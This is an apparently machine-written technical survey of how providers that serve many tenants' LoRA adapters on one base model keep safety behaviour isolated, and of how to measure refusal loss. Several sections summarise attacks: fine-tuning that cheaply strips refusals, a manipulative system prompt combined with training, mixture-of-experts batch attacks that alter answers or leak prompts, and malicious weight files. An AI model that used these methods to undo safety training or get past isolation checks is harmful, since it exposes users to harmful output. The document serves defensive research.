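# Safety isolation when one base model serves many tenants' adapters

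## How one base model serves many adapters

Companies that host large language models often serve many customers at once from one base model, a network of billions of numbers called weights. The base model is trained both to write useful text and to decline certain requests, such as those for help with making a weapon. The company that runs the servers is the provider, and each customer is a tenant. A tenant wants the model to do a particular task, such as answering insurance questions or turning plain English into database queries, so it supplies an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour for the requests it applies to. The tenant also supplies a written policy on what the model may do for its users. Much of that policy reaches the model as a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the provider or the tenant puts in front of the user's message.

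Safety isolation aims to keep one tenant's adapter or policy from weakening the model's safety behaviour, whether for that tenant's users or for anyone else's. Safety behaviour means how the model responds to requests that its provider wants it to refuse or handle with care. How hard isolation is to achieve depends a good deal on what the tenants share inside the server.

Tenants share a base model because giving each one a separate model would take far more storage and leave hardware idle. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues calculate that a hundred separate versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, take about 35 terabytes, compared with about 354 gigabytes for one base model and a hundred adapters. Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems*, analysed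 a week of production requests at a firm they call Company X, which had over a thousand adapters deployed. For one model in one region, five adapters received more than 70% of the requests, and each of the rest received far less than 1%. A graphics processor (GPU, the chip that does the model's arithmetic) reserved for one of these less-used adapters would be idle most of the day.

### What an adapter adds

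A language model is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications. LoRA leaves each weight matrix W₀ as it is and trains a correction beside it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. The person training the adapter chooses the rank r, which is usually far smaller than d or k. The number α sets the scale of the correction.

The attention matrices in the seven-billion-weight Llama models are 4096 by 4096, so each holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, so the adapter adds 131,072 numbers per matrix, or 0.78%. A reduces an input of 4096 numbers to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4096. The adapter's output is therefore a weighted sum of B's 16 columns, which are the same for every input. This sum is added to the base matrix's output unchanged when α = 16 and doubled when α = 32. The value of α is stored in a small configuration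 file next to the matrices, and changing it there changes the model's behaviour even though the matrices stay the same.

A small adapter can change a model's behaviour substantially, so the 0.78% figure should not be read as a measure of how much an adapter can do. In *Pin Once, Swap Light*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of several ranks and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The unadapted model got 3.9% right. A rank-1 adapter of 0.85 megabytes produced most of the improvement, raising the score to 49.7%, while a rank-16 adapter sixteen times as large reached only 53.9%.

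Real adapters tend to have a rank higher than 1. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (Kliukovkin, 2026) surveyed 7,051 public LoRA adapters for seven popular base models and found a median rank of 16, with 2.1% above rank 128. Three quarters of the adapters modify all seven large matrices in each layer of the model.

### One request through the server

The current way of serving adapters comes from two systems from late 2023, *Punica* (Chen, Ye et al., 2023) and *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao et al., 2023). Both are based on the observation that tenants' models are nearly identical, so most of the work is the same for every tenant's request.

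Each request contains a prompt and the name of an adapter. In vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, the adapter's name goes in the field that normally holds the model's name, as vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* page shows. vLLM can also load new adapters while it runs, though the same page warns against enabling this in production outside an isolated, fully trusted environment. A scheduler assigns the request to a GPU with room. If the adapter is not yet in that GPU's memory, the server copies it there from main memory. In Punica, the GPU keeps processing other tenants' requests during the copy.

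The model then works in two stages. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt and produces the first token, which is a word or a piece of one. During decode, it produces one more token per step until the answer is complete. A decode step for a single request uses little of the GPU's capacity, so servers run many requests together as a batch. Chen and colleagues found that increasing the batch from 1 request to 32 lengthened a step from 11 to 13 milliseconds for short texts and from 17 to 34 milliseconds for longer ones.

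Ordinary batching works only if every request passes through the same weights, and with adapters they don't. The way round this is to leave the LoRA formula unsummed. For request i in the batch, with input xᵢ, the server computes

yᵢ = W₀xᵢ + sᵢBᵢAᵢxᵢ

where Bᵢ, Aᵢ and the scale sᵢ = α/r belong to the adapter that request i named. The first term uses the same matrix for everybody, so the GPU does it for the whole batch in one large multiplication. For the second term a special GPU routine groups the rows by adapter, fetches each group's small matrices and adds each group's own correction. In the 4096-by-4096 example the second term costs 131,072 multiplications per row against 16.8 million for the first.

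The gain is large when there are many tenants. On a 70-billion-parameter model, Punica produced 441 to 446 tokens per second regardless of how requests were distributed across adapters. vLLM produced 21 to 25, because at the time it had no adapter support and could batch requests only if they used the same adapter. Most of that advantage has since disappeared, since Kliukovkin reports that vLLM now has its own adapter routines, credited to Punica in the source code.

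In the second formula, no other tenant's matrices appear in row i. As long as the server pairs each row with the right adapter, a badly behaved adapter in the same batch cannot change what other tenants' users read, apart from possible rounding differences. The formula does not guarantee correct pairing, which depends on the server's bookkeeping.

The formula does not prevent one adapter from slowing another. Jaiswal and colleagues served a rank-8 and a rank-128 adapter from one Llama 7B instance, and the slowest 5% of rank-8 requests took at least 84% longer to return their first token than when the instance served only rank-8 requests. The GPU routines size their work to the largest rank in the batch, so a small adapter runs slower when it shares a batch with a larger one.

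### Where adapters wait, and for how long

GPU memory has to hold the base model, the adapters in use and the working memory of every open request. S-LoRA therefore keeps all adapters in the server's main memory and copies to the GPU only those the current batch needs. With rank-8 adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model and a single A100 GPU, Sheng and colleagues measured 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. The drop is small because a batch holds a limited number of requests, which limits how many adapters are active at once.

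An adapter's size depends on its rank and on the number of matrices it modifies. *CARASERVE* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives about 100 mebibytes for a rank-64 adapter on three attention matrices per layer of Llama2-7B. This is consistent with 64 × 8192 numbers per matrix, three matrices per layer, 32 layers and two bytes per number, which come to 101 million bytes. *Predictive-LoRA* (Ni, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives about 13 megabytes at rank 8 for the same base model. In Kliukovkin's census, the median adapter file for an 8-billion-weight model is 160 mebibytes, about twice what the adapter occupies on the GPU, because most people store adapters at higher precision than servers use. Jaiswal and colleagues estimate 2 gigabytes per adapter for a 200-billion-weight model.

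Published loading times differ by a factor of ten or more. Chen and colleagues report about 2 milliseconds to copy a whole adapter from main memory, well within a 30-millisecond decode step. Ni and colleagues report 28 to 45 milliseconds for a rank-64 adapter, depending on the connection's speed and what else is using it. The delays add up under load, because in many engines a newly arrived request holds up the ones already running. Li and colleagues, the CaraServe team, found that with 512 rank-64 adapters, loading took 10% of total request time at 3 requests per second and 20% at 9. Loading in production may be slower still. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) reports an average of 4.4 seconds over 27,415 adapter loads, although it studies a different kind of model, a commercial image generator.

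Main memory runs out too. Walker and Baraniuk's *Scute* (2026) tested 1,024 tenants on one workstation GPU, where a rank-64 adapter took 0.34 gigabytes. The standard engine kept 48 adapters on the GPU and 256 more in main memory, and it read the rest from storage when a request named them. Once the adapters in active use outnumber the slots on the GPU, service can collapse suddenly. Zhang, Liang and colleagues call this the residency cliff in *CLIMB*. They made requests for absent adapters queue outside the engine, which cut the wait for a first token among the slowest 1% of priority requests from 38.7 seconds to 13.1, though that is still a long wait.

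### Merged and unmerged adapters

The serving described so far is unmerged, meaning the adapter stays separate from the base model at run time. The alternative is to add the adapter to the base weights once, store W = W₀ + (α/r)BA, and serve the result as an ordinary model. A merged adapter adds no computation per token, but that copy of the weights now serves only one tenant. Hu and colleagues suggested subtracting one adapter and adding the next when tenants change, which saves memory but makes tenants take turns. When Sheng and colleagues compared the two approaches on one GPU, merging performed better with a single adapter but worse with more than two, because switching left the GPU underused.

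Large providers have reason to use both merged and unmerged adapters. Jaiswal and colleagues suggest merging the five busiest adapters at Company X into copies of the base model on dedicated servers and letting the rest share. Most of the traffic would then go to the dedicated servers, but nearly all the tenants would be in shared batches. This matters for safety because an unmerged server can answer the next request with the plain base model by leaving out the adapter's correction, while a merged server no longer has the plain base model until somebody restores it.

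Some newer designs add a shared adapter between the base model and each tenant's own adapter. In *Pin Once, Swap Light*, the provider uses public data to train a shared adapter for a field such as coding, and each tenant trains only a tiny addition to it. The provider may merge the shared adapter into the base weights when a server starts. Every tenant on that server then runs on weights that differ from those of the original safety-trained model, so a refusal test of the original can't establish how the merged weights will behave.

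Compress-then-Serve, a method from 2025, mixes tenants further by rewriting a whole collection of adapters in terms of one shared set of matrices to save memory. Each tenant's stored adapter then depends partly on the other tenants' adapters, and the provider has to recompute the shared matrices when a tenant joins or leaves. The row-by-row separation described above does not cover this dependence. The rewriting also changes what the adapters do. In tests by Li and colleagues, who were proposing a competing method, accuracy at rank 16 fell from 53.9% to 49.0% on GSM8K and from 21.3% to 3.5% on Spider, a test of writing database queries. It is an open question whether refusals survive compression any better than the ability to write database queries.

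### Prompts and caches

A system prompt is text that the model processes at the start of the prefill stage, using whichever adapter the request named. It doesn't change any weights. The model also processes the provider's standing instructions with the tenant's adapter, so how closely the output follows them depends on the adapted model.

As the model processes text, it stores two lists of numbers per token at every layer, the keys and the values, so that it does not have to reprocess the text for each new token. This KV cache takes up a lot of memory. According to the CaraServe paper by Li and colleagues, the cache for only 200 tokens of Llama2-7B takes as much memory as a 100-mebibyte adapter, which is half a mebibyte per token. A prefix cache is a KV cache that the server keeps after a request ends and reuses for later requests that begin with the same text. System prompts are well suited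 to prefix caching because they open every conversation.

Adapters limit this reuse. Most alter the matrices that produce keys and values, and the others still change the inputs to later layers. Keys and values cached under one adapter are therefore generally invalid under another, so a correct prefix cache has to record the adapter along with the text. Suppose a provider puts the same 1,000 tokens of rules before every tenant's prompt. On Llama2-7B, one cached copy takes 500 mebibytes, so a hundred tenants, each with its own adapter, need close to 50 gigabytes.

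People look for ways to share caches across adapters to avoid that overhead. Kliukovkin counts nine systems at this stage, all from 2025 or 2026, and all but one either produce approximate results or need specially trained adapters. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) lists sharing between tenants as a source of critical privacy and security vulnerabilities. A shared cache can leak what another tenant wrote, for example through response times.

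### What the serving research has tested

Kliukovkin's study, from November 2026, is the best guide to current work. It covers 62 systems for serving many variants of one base model, half of them dated 2026, and describes each using the same 25 fields. Of the 27 papers that compare themselves with vLLM, some use its adapter support as the baseline, some use merged copies, and some use the bare base model, so their claimed speed-ups can't be compared directly. Among the 47 systems that state a number, the median number of adapters in the main experiment is 20, far fewer than the thousands mentioned in the papers' titles. Production engines have mostly adopted the first generation of ideas: batched corrections, a cache of recently used adapters, and routing to a server that already holds the right one.

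The study finds very little on safety. Trust is a design goal in one of the 62 systems. None addresses the admission of untrusted adapters, and research on backdoored adapters, which hide behaviour that only a certain word or pattern triggers, has no connection yet to the serving path. In S-LoRA and CLIMB, "admission control" means dropping or queueing requests when the server is too busy. The measurements also concern performance. Punica, S-LoRA and Predictive-LoRA report throughput, delay and memory, and *Pin Once, Swap Light* also reports accuracy on mathematics and coding. Li and colleagues promise strict isolation of tenants' data, by which they mean that no tenant's private data goes into the shared adapter. Their accuracy and speed tests do not measure refusals.

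Twelve of the 62 systems ran their serving experiments only on adapters filled with artificial weights, and 26 do not say what they used. Random weights are good enough for timing, as Chen and colleagues point out, but a refusal rate measured on them would be meaningless. None of the study's 25 fields covers safety behaviour, and Kliukovkin did not read 15 of the papers to the end of their appendices, so the count may have missed a refusal test. Six more papers were behind paywalls or bot protection, and the abstracts of three mention fairness, isolation or trusted hardware. These seem unlikely to change the findings much.

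*Symbiosis* (Gupta, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) describes the only system with trust as a goal. Gupta and colleagues note that the usual engines run the adapter in the same process as the base model, where the provider can read it. In Symbiosis, the tenant keeps its adapter and the attention layers on its own machine and sends disguised intermediate results to a shared server that runs the base layers. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), which is outside the 62, uses protected hardware to hide the adapter from the cloud operator and the user's prompt from both the operator and the adapter's owner. These designs protect tenants from a prying provider, but they also make it harder for a provider to check what an adapter will do, because it can't inspect the hidden weights. The provider would have to judge the adapter by its answers or require the tenant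 to submit it for inspection first.

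## Which failures stay with one tenant and which reach others

Suppose two tenants share a server, and tenant 1 trains an adapter that makes the model answer requests it used to refuse. If the server keeps adapters unmerged and does its bookkeeping correctly, only tenant 1's users get the model with weakened safety behaviour. Harm reaches tenant 2 when something else on the server breaks the separation, which can happen in at least eight ways.

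### Why the arithmetic keeps tenants apart

Write t for the tenant that sent request i. The batched formula given earlier then becomes

yᵢ = W₀xᵢ + sₜBₜAₜxᵢ

For a request from tenant 2, yᵢ = W₀xᵢ + s₂B₂A₂xᵢ, which does not include tenant 1's matrices, B₁ and A₁. Tenant 1 could fill them with random numbers without changing yᵢ.

The argument so far covers one matrix, but a model has hundreds. In an ordinary ("dense") language model, the steps between the matrices work on one token at a time, except for attention, which combines a token with earlier tokens of the same request. Tenant 2's text enters the first layer with no contribution from tenant 1, so the first layer's output has none either. That output is the second layer's input, so the same holds for every later layer.

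Servers generally don't keep tenants' numbers physically apart, and the argument doesn't require them to. *A Note on LoRA* (2024) describes stacking every adapter for a layer into one block of memory and masking out all but the one in use. *EpiLoRA* (Tran and Yu, 2026) computes the output in tiles that can hold rows from several tenants. Isolation therefore depends on the server using the right index, and one wrong index can apply tenant 1's entire adapter to tenant 2's request.

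Kliukovkin classifies 33 of the 62 serving systems as exact, meaning that their outputs match those of plain unmerged serving, and 25 as approximate. The argument above also applies to the exact systems. An approximate system may still keep tenants apart. For example, LoRazor and PreFT save time by dropping an adapter partway through a request, which affects only that request. Other approximate systems do mix tenants, so a provider has to check what each approximation shares between them.

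Tenant 1's users have no such protection, because the term s₁B₁A₁xᵢ is part of the computation behind every response they read. If a user wants the harmful answer, the victim may have no connection to either tenant.

### How harm crosses between tenants

The simplest failure is a wrong value of t. Punica's scheduler may move a request to another GPU halfway through an answer, where the server reprocesses the text so far. The adapter's name must be passed along correctly in every such move. Even if the name is correct, the file it refers to can be wrong if somebody has overwritten tenant 2's adapter in storage.

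Merging an adapter changes W₀, so a server that has merged tenant 1's adapter computes (W₀ + s₁B₁A₁)xᵢ + s₂B₂A₂xᵢ for a request from tenant 2. Some systems, such as dLoRA, switch between merged and unmerged modes to save work, so they must finish removing one tenant's adapter before serving another tenant. Subtracting the adapter in rounded arithmetic may not restore the original weights exactly, which is a reason to reload them from a clean copy.

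Merging can also erase an adapter's effect. Large models increasingly store their weights in 8 or 4 bits, which allows only a coarse set of values. Tran and Yu point out that rounding the merged weights to those values leaves a weight unchanged unless its update exceeds half the gap between adjacent values, so a small adapter can vanish. If that adapter was there to make the model more careful, the unmerged version could pass a refusal test that the merged version would fail.

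With composition, the server applies two or more adapters to one request and intentionally includes tenant 1's term in the sum. Two adapters that each pass a safety test may fail it when combined.

If the server reuses keys and values that it computed with tenant 1's adapter, tenant 2's answer depends on B₁ and A₁, even when every adapter is correctly labelled. *ForkKV* (2026) reports a 21.0% loss of accuracy from reusing a whole KV cache across adapters, although the reused cache was about 92.4% similar to the correct one. Sharing only part of the cache can also carry the first adapter's influence, though less obviously. In *LRAgent* (2026), several agents with different adapters read the same text and share the part of the cache that comes from the base weights. That part is W₀ times the layer's input, which earlier layers have already changed by applying the first agent's adapter. This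 approximation may be reasonable when one tenant owns all the agents, but it breaks isolation between tenants.

Two more routes bypass the formula. Some weight files, notably those in Python's pickle format, can run code when a program opens them, and code running inside the server can read any tenant's prompts or alter any weight. The second route is heavy use of GPU memory by one tenant, which leaves less for the rest. Kliukovkin found that none of the 62 systems addresses performance isolation between tenants. Slow responses become a safety problem if the provider relies on a guard model, a separate classifier that checks inputs or outputs against a written policy, and the server sends answers even when the guard model times out. One tenant's heavy use can then cause another tenant's answers to be sent without the safety check.

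### Compression that learns from everybody's adapters

Brüel Gabrielsson, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Compress then Serve*, replace each tenant's product BₜAₜ with UΣₜVᵀ. The matrices U and V are common to the whole collection, and only the small matrix Σₜ belongs to the tenant. The method chooses all three to minimise the sum, over all tenants t, of

‖BₜAₜ − UΣₜVᵀ‖²

Tenant 2's requests now pass through U and V, which depend on B₁ and A₁. Tenant 1 can therefore affect what tenant 2's users get, but it can't insert arbitrary behaviour. In the version where U and V have perpendicular columns, the best Σ₂ keeps whatever part of tenant 2's own adapter fits the shared directions, which tenant 1 helps to determine. For example, if two rank-1 adapters act in perpendicular directions and share a rank-1 basis, the error is smallest when the basis keeps the larger adapter and discards the smaller.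 If tenant 2's adapter is the smaller one, its users get the plain base model, without any extra caution that tenant 2 had trained into its adapter.

Compressing real collections of adapters also loses a good deal. Brüel Gabrielsson and colleagues prove that compression is lossless only if the shared rank is at least the combined rank of the adapters, which in practice is nearly always the sum of their ranks. For 1,000 equally large and mutually perpendicular adapters with a shared rank of 16, their bound gives a loss of at least 1 − 16²/1000, or about 74% of the total squared size. Real adapters overlap more than these, and compressing similar ones in separate clusters reduces the loss. In their tests, task performance held up at errors of around 60%.

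*Pin Once, Swap Light* (Li and colleagues) warns that a basis built from private adapters may compromise data isolation. It also argues that updating a shared basis as tenants join can silently change results for existing tenants. The paper measures neither effect, though the second follows from the mathematics. Its method trains the shared part on public data, which stops tenants from influencing one another through it. A provider that compresses private adapters together should rerun every tenant's refusal test each time it recomputes the shared basis, because the earlier approval was for different weights.

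### Mixture-of-experts models

The per-row argument assumed a dense model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. One tenant's requests can then affect another's answers even if no tenant has an adapter.

Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, studied designs that cap the number of tokens an expert accepts per batch. The cap is CkN/n, where N is the number of tokens in the batch, n the number of experts, k the number of experts per token and C the slack. Once an expert is full, the model drops further tokens or sends them elsewhere. In a test on Mixtral, other prompts in the batch filled an expert and changed the model's likeliest answer to 1+1 from 2 to 1. The setting was artificial because the researchers added the cap, which Mixtral lacks by default, and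 controlled the other seven prompts in the batch and the order of the batch. The attack worked with caps of up to 40% of the batch's tokens and failed at 50% and above. The researchers recommend more slack and a random batch order. Removing the cap stops the attack entirely. *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) used token dropping to leak another user's prompt, but assumed that the attacker had full access to the model's weights and could repeatedly control what else was in the batch.

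Newer serving methods create a similar dependence to gain speed. Fetching experts' weights from memory takes much of the decoding time, so the server limits how many experts the whole batch uses. *Opportunistic Expert Activation* (2025) fills some of a token's expert slots with experts already loaded for other tokens in the batch. *BASE* (Abbasi, Shi and Kolouri, 2026) loads the experts whose removal would most change the batch's combined output. The server is therefore more likely to leave out an expert that matters only to one tenant's requests when those requests are a minority of the batch.

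The effect on quality depends heavily on the limit. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model under a tight limit, Abbasi and colleagues found that Opportunistic Expert Activation cut average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 82.5% to 43.0%. With a looser limit, their own method stayed within 0.4 points of the full model. The benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, so a provider would need to measure refusals separately, using batches of mixed traffic.

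### Is it enough to isolate the context?

*Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) argues that tenants can safely share the inference layer because only the context (the text the model receives) needs isolating. The paper's system labels each document with its owner and checks permissions around every search, so that only permitted documents reach the prompt. In a trial with three synthetic tenants and 300 documents, searches without these checks returned another tenant's material in 98–100% of cross-tenant attempts. With the checks, no cross-tenant attempt succeeded, and neither did any of 90 attempts to bypass them with manipulative prompts.

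This is good evidence that the design keeps documents confidential when tenants share one model. But the experiments did not include tenant adapters, which undermine the claim in two ways. The tenants no longer run the same model, so a perfectly isolated prompt can still get an unsafe answer if it goes through the wrong adapter. An adapter may also have memorised its tenant's training records and reproduce them for anyone whose request reaches it. Arceo and Narsing acknowledge that their design does not cover what a model memorises from training. They also leave out compromised servers and side channels, which leak information through timing or resource use.

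The permission checks would still work, because they run outside the model and an adapter that makes the model ignore instructions can't change them. The provider has to add control over which adapter and which cache a request may use, based on the tenant's verified identity. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* cleanly separates adapters by giving each one its own protected virtual machine, and notes that batching several adapters would require separate keys and KV caches for each tenant.

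### Testing whether tenants are isolated

A provider can check the per-row argument on its own server by running tenant 2's prompts with and without tenant 1's adapter and comparing the answers. Rounding complicates the comparison because adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order GPU routines use depends partly on batch size. When two candidate tokens are nearly tied, that small difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

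*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often batching affects refusals. In three small models, automatic scoring found changes in 0.51% of safety results and 0.14% of ordinary ability results. A manual review of 63 changed answers found 17 real changes in behaviour, which implies a rate of about 0.16%. Kadadekar then reran 55 of the sensitive prompts. The standard vLLM engine changed 22 of the labels, while a batch-invariant mode, which keeps the calculation the same at any batch size, changed none.

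Kadadekar also varied which requests shared a batch and found no overall effect on safety. That is weaker reassurance than it sounds. The experiment could detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more, and it confirmed that requests had really shared a batch in just 22.1% of cases. Of the 31 changes that did occur, 28 were towards unsafe answers. The study did not test tenants' adapters, but its paired design adapts easily to them:

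1. **Baseline.** Tenant 1's adapter is absent. Tenant 2's prompts share batches with requests that use a harmless adapter of the same rank, applied to the same matrices.
2. **Resident.** The provider loads tenant 1's adapter, but no request uses it.
3. **Active.** The neighbouring requests use tenant 1's adapter, with the same prompts, answer lengths and batch size as before.

Tenant 2's prompts should include harmful requests, harmless ones that look similar, and ordinary questions. The model should always pick its most likely token, and the provider should log which requests shared each batch. If the engine has a batch-invariant mode that works with adapters, all three conditions should give identical output, and any difference is a defect. In the normal production mode, the provider runs the baseline twice to see how many refusals change through rounding alone, then checks whether more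 change when tenant 1 is active. If there are no changes in 3,000 independent prompts, the provider can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.1%.

It also helps to replace tenant 1's adapter with one trained to end every answer with the same nonsense word. If the word turns up in tenant 2's answers, rounding can't be the explanation. The provider should repeat this test after reusing an evicted adapter's memory slot, after sending the same opening text under both adapters with prefix caching on, and after a merged server returns to unmerged mode. A contaminated cache may affect the answers too weakly to produce the word, so the paired comparison is still needed.

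### Routes and controls

| Actor | Victim | Route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant 1 | Its own users, and people they may harm | Its adapter lowers the refusal rate | Test refusals before loading; keep some checks outside the adapted model |
| Provider by mistake, or an intruder in storage | Tenant 2's users | Wrong or replaced adapter | Tie the adapter to the verified tenant; check the file's fingerprint |
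| Provider | Everyone on that server | Adapter merged into shared weights | Use a dedicated server; restore weights from a clean copy |
| Whoever combines adapters | Users of the combination | Composition | Allow only combinations that have passed a test together |
| Provider's cache | Tenant 2's users | Keys and values from another adapter | Include tenant and exact adapter version in the cache key |
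| Author of a malicious file | Everyone on that server | Code that runs during loading | Accept formats that hold only numbers; open files in an isolated process |
| Heavy user | Other tenants | Exhausted memory or adapter slots | Set quotas; withhold answers when the guard model is unavailable |
| Any tenant in a compressed collection | The others in it | Shared basis | Build the basis from public data, or retest everyone after each change |
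| Neighbour in the batch | Other tenants in the batch | Limits on experts | Choose experts for each token separately, without a cap; otherwise test refusals under mixed traffic |

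## Measuring what an adapter does to safety behaviour

Correct serving protects other tenants from a bad adapter but not the adapter's own users, so the provider has to find out what the adapter does before anyone relies on it. The adapter's stated purpose is a poor guide to this. *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (Zou, 2026) tested an adapter trained to follow instructions. The adapter raised the model's score on a numerical test from 13% to 63%, but the share of prompts on which the model met every checkable instruction fell from 25% to 14%. This was the paper's most extreme case, and one other configuration showed almost no mismatch. Still, if an adapter's stated purpose doesn't reliably predict its effect on its own task, it is unlikely to predict its effect on refusals.

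### The before-and-after test

The provider sends a fixed set of requests to the base model with and without the adapter, and compares the two answers to each request. Everything else stays the same, including the chat format, the maximum answer length and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. For harmful requests, the refusal rate is the share that the model declines, and the attack success rate is the share that gets a harmful answer, as judged by a stated grader. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a model can also dodge the question or write nonsense.

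Whether an adapter appears to make a model safer can depend on which harmful requests are used to test it. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, combined 1,840 requests from four collections. A Llama model with eight billion weights, trained on school mathematics, was safer than its base on one collection (SORRY-Bench) and less safe on another (BeaverTails-Intent), so a provider that used only one of these two could have reached either conclusion.

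An adapter that refuses everything would get a perfect refusal rate, so the test also needs harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Declining one of these is a false refusal. XSTest, a common collection, has 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones that resemble them.

General collections of harmful requests rarely cover the harm that a particular tenant's users could do. *SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025), a study of telecom models, used 125 harmful requests written by experts on topics such as network access, signalling and subscriber privacy. A provider can ask for a similar set in each tenant's field. Some of these requests should copy the format of the tenant's normal traffic. If an adapter answers only multiple-choice questions, for instance, Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest turning the harmful requests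 into multiple-choice questions.

The provider should run all of this with and without the tenant's system prompt, which makes four runs: base and adapted model, each with and without the prompt. The prompt has an effect of its own. In Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the untrained GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful grade of answer to between 1.8% and 5.5% of requests, depending on which of three system prompts it had. A fair comparison therefore uses the same prompt on both sides. Prompt and training can also combine. One manipulative system prompt left the original model's refusals intact, but after training on ten examples built around that prompt, the model gave the most harmful grade of answer 87.3% of the time. Testing the prompt on the base model alone would have missed this. (Whether the adapted model obeys the rules in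 a tenant's prompt is a separate question.)

### What counts as a harmful answer

The simplest grader searches an answer for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". *Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues), for example, counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of the refusal phrases on a list. This method mistakes a refusal for a harmful answer when an adapted model declines in its tenant's house style, using words that aren't on the list. It also mistakes a harmful answer for a refusal when the model apologises first and then gives the instructions. Training often changes how answers begin, so a keyword grader can report a change in safety when only the phrasing has changed.

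Most recent studies instead have another language model grade each answer against a written rule. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) counts a disclaimer followed by harmful content as an answer. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) counts partial help as harmful if somebody could act on it, and the researchers checked their grader against 624 answers they had labelled themselves. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses four labels: refusal, deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance and incoherent text.

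The label for incoherent text is particularly useful with adapters. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a four-billion-weight Qwen model on ARC, a set of science questions whose answers are single letters. Llama Guard, a widely used guard model, marked 27.0% of the model's answers harmful before this training and 48.7% after. But most of one such model's answers to the safety questions were single characters, and Llama Guard had marked many of them unsafe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring the fluency of the answers alongside every safety score.

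A model can also comply with a harmful request without causing harm. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, where two adapted models both complied with a request for insults. One wrote a harmless remark about the economy, which scored 0.04 on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, and the other wrote abuse that scored 0.90. A provider can reasonably measure either compliance or harm, but it has to use the same measure before and after adding the adapter.

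Measuring false refusals requires a separate grader. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used a grader that was right on 98% of 120 test answers in its safety evaluation. On harmless requests, that grader's agreement with people was only 0.48, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a grader written for the paper to judge such requests reached 0.81. Grading is difficult partly because a model can help with the acceptable part of a request and decline the rest. *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron* (2026) handles this with a middle category, safe partial compliance.

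Using two graders from different model families partly protects against the quirks of either. Cao and colleagues' two graders agreed on 98.7% of answers from models with LoRA adapters, and on 93.3% from models with all their weights retrained, whose answers were less fluent. But nobody checked those labels by hand, and two graders can make the same mistake.

### How much refusal adapters lose

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples, and making a LoRA adapter is one way to do it. Two studies from October 2023 showed how easily fine-tuning removes refusals. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples, and the share of its answers rated most harmful rose from 1.8% to 91.8%. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish used LoRA to cut a 70-billion-weight model's refusal rate to about 1%, with one GPU and less than $200 (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety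 Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023).

Training on harmless data also made models less safe, which is a more troubling result for a provider with honest tenants. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers, its rate of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% on the same data.

SafeCOMM shows the same thing in a realistic commercial setting. Djuhera and colleagues trained three models with seven or eight billion weights on questions and answers about telecom standards. With the largest dataset, of 600,000 examples, the share of harmful answers to the 125 telecom requests rose from 2.3% to 28.0% for Llama 2, from 5.5% to 22.0% for Llama 3.1 and from 7.0% to 26.0% for Qwen 2. A dataset of only 80 examples, a fifth of them held back for testing, still raised the three rates to between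 14% and 18%. A small training set is therefore not a good reason for a provider to exempt an adapter from testing. The exact figures are uncertain because Llama Guard was the only grader and, with 125 requests, a rate of 22% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

The broadest recent evidence comes from Cao and colleagues, who reported in November 2026 on 138 versions of eight models, all fine-tuned on harmless data. Of these, 120 used LoRA at rank 16, with 1,600 training examples each. Three of the datasets consist of instructions and answers (Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca), and two consist of exam-like tasks (GSM8K for school mathematics and MedQA for medicine). The researchers trained every combination of model and dataset with three random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the examples. They tested each version on 288 harmful requests. The table gives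 the share of these requests that each model complied with.

| Base model | Before training | After instruction data | After task data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 9.7–23.6% | 1.7–5.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 6.9–47.6% | 0.3–35.8% |
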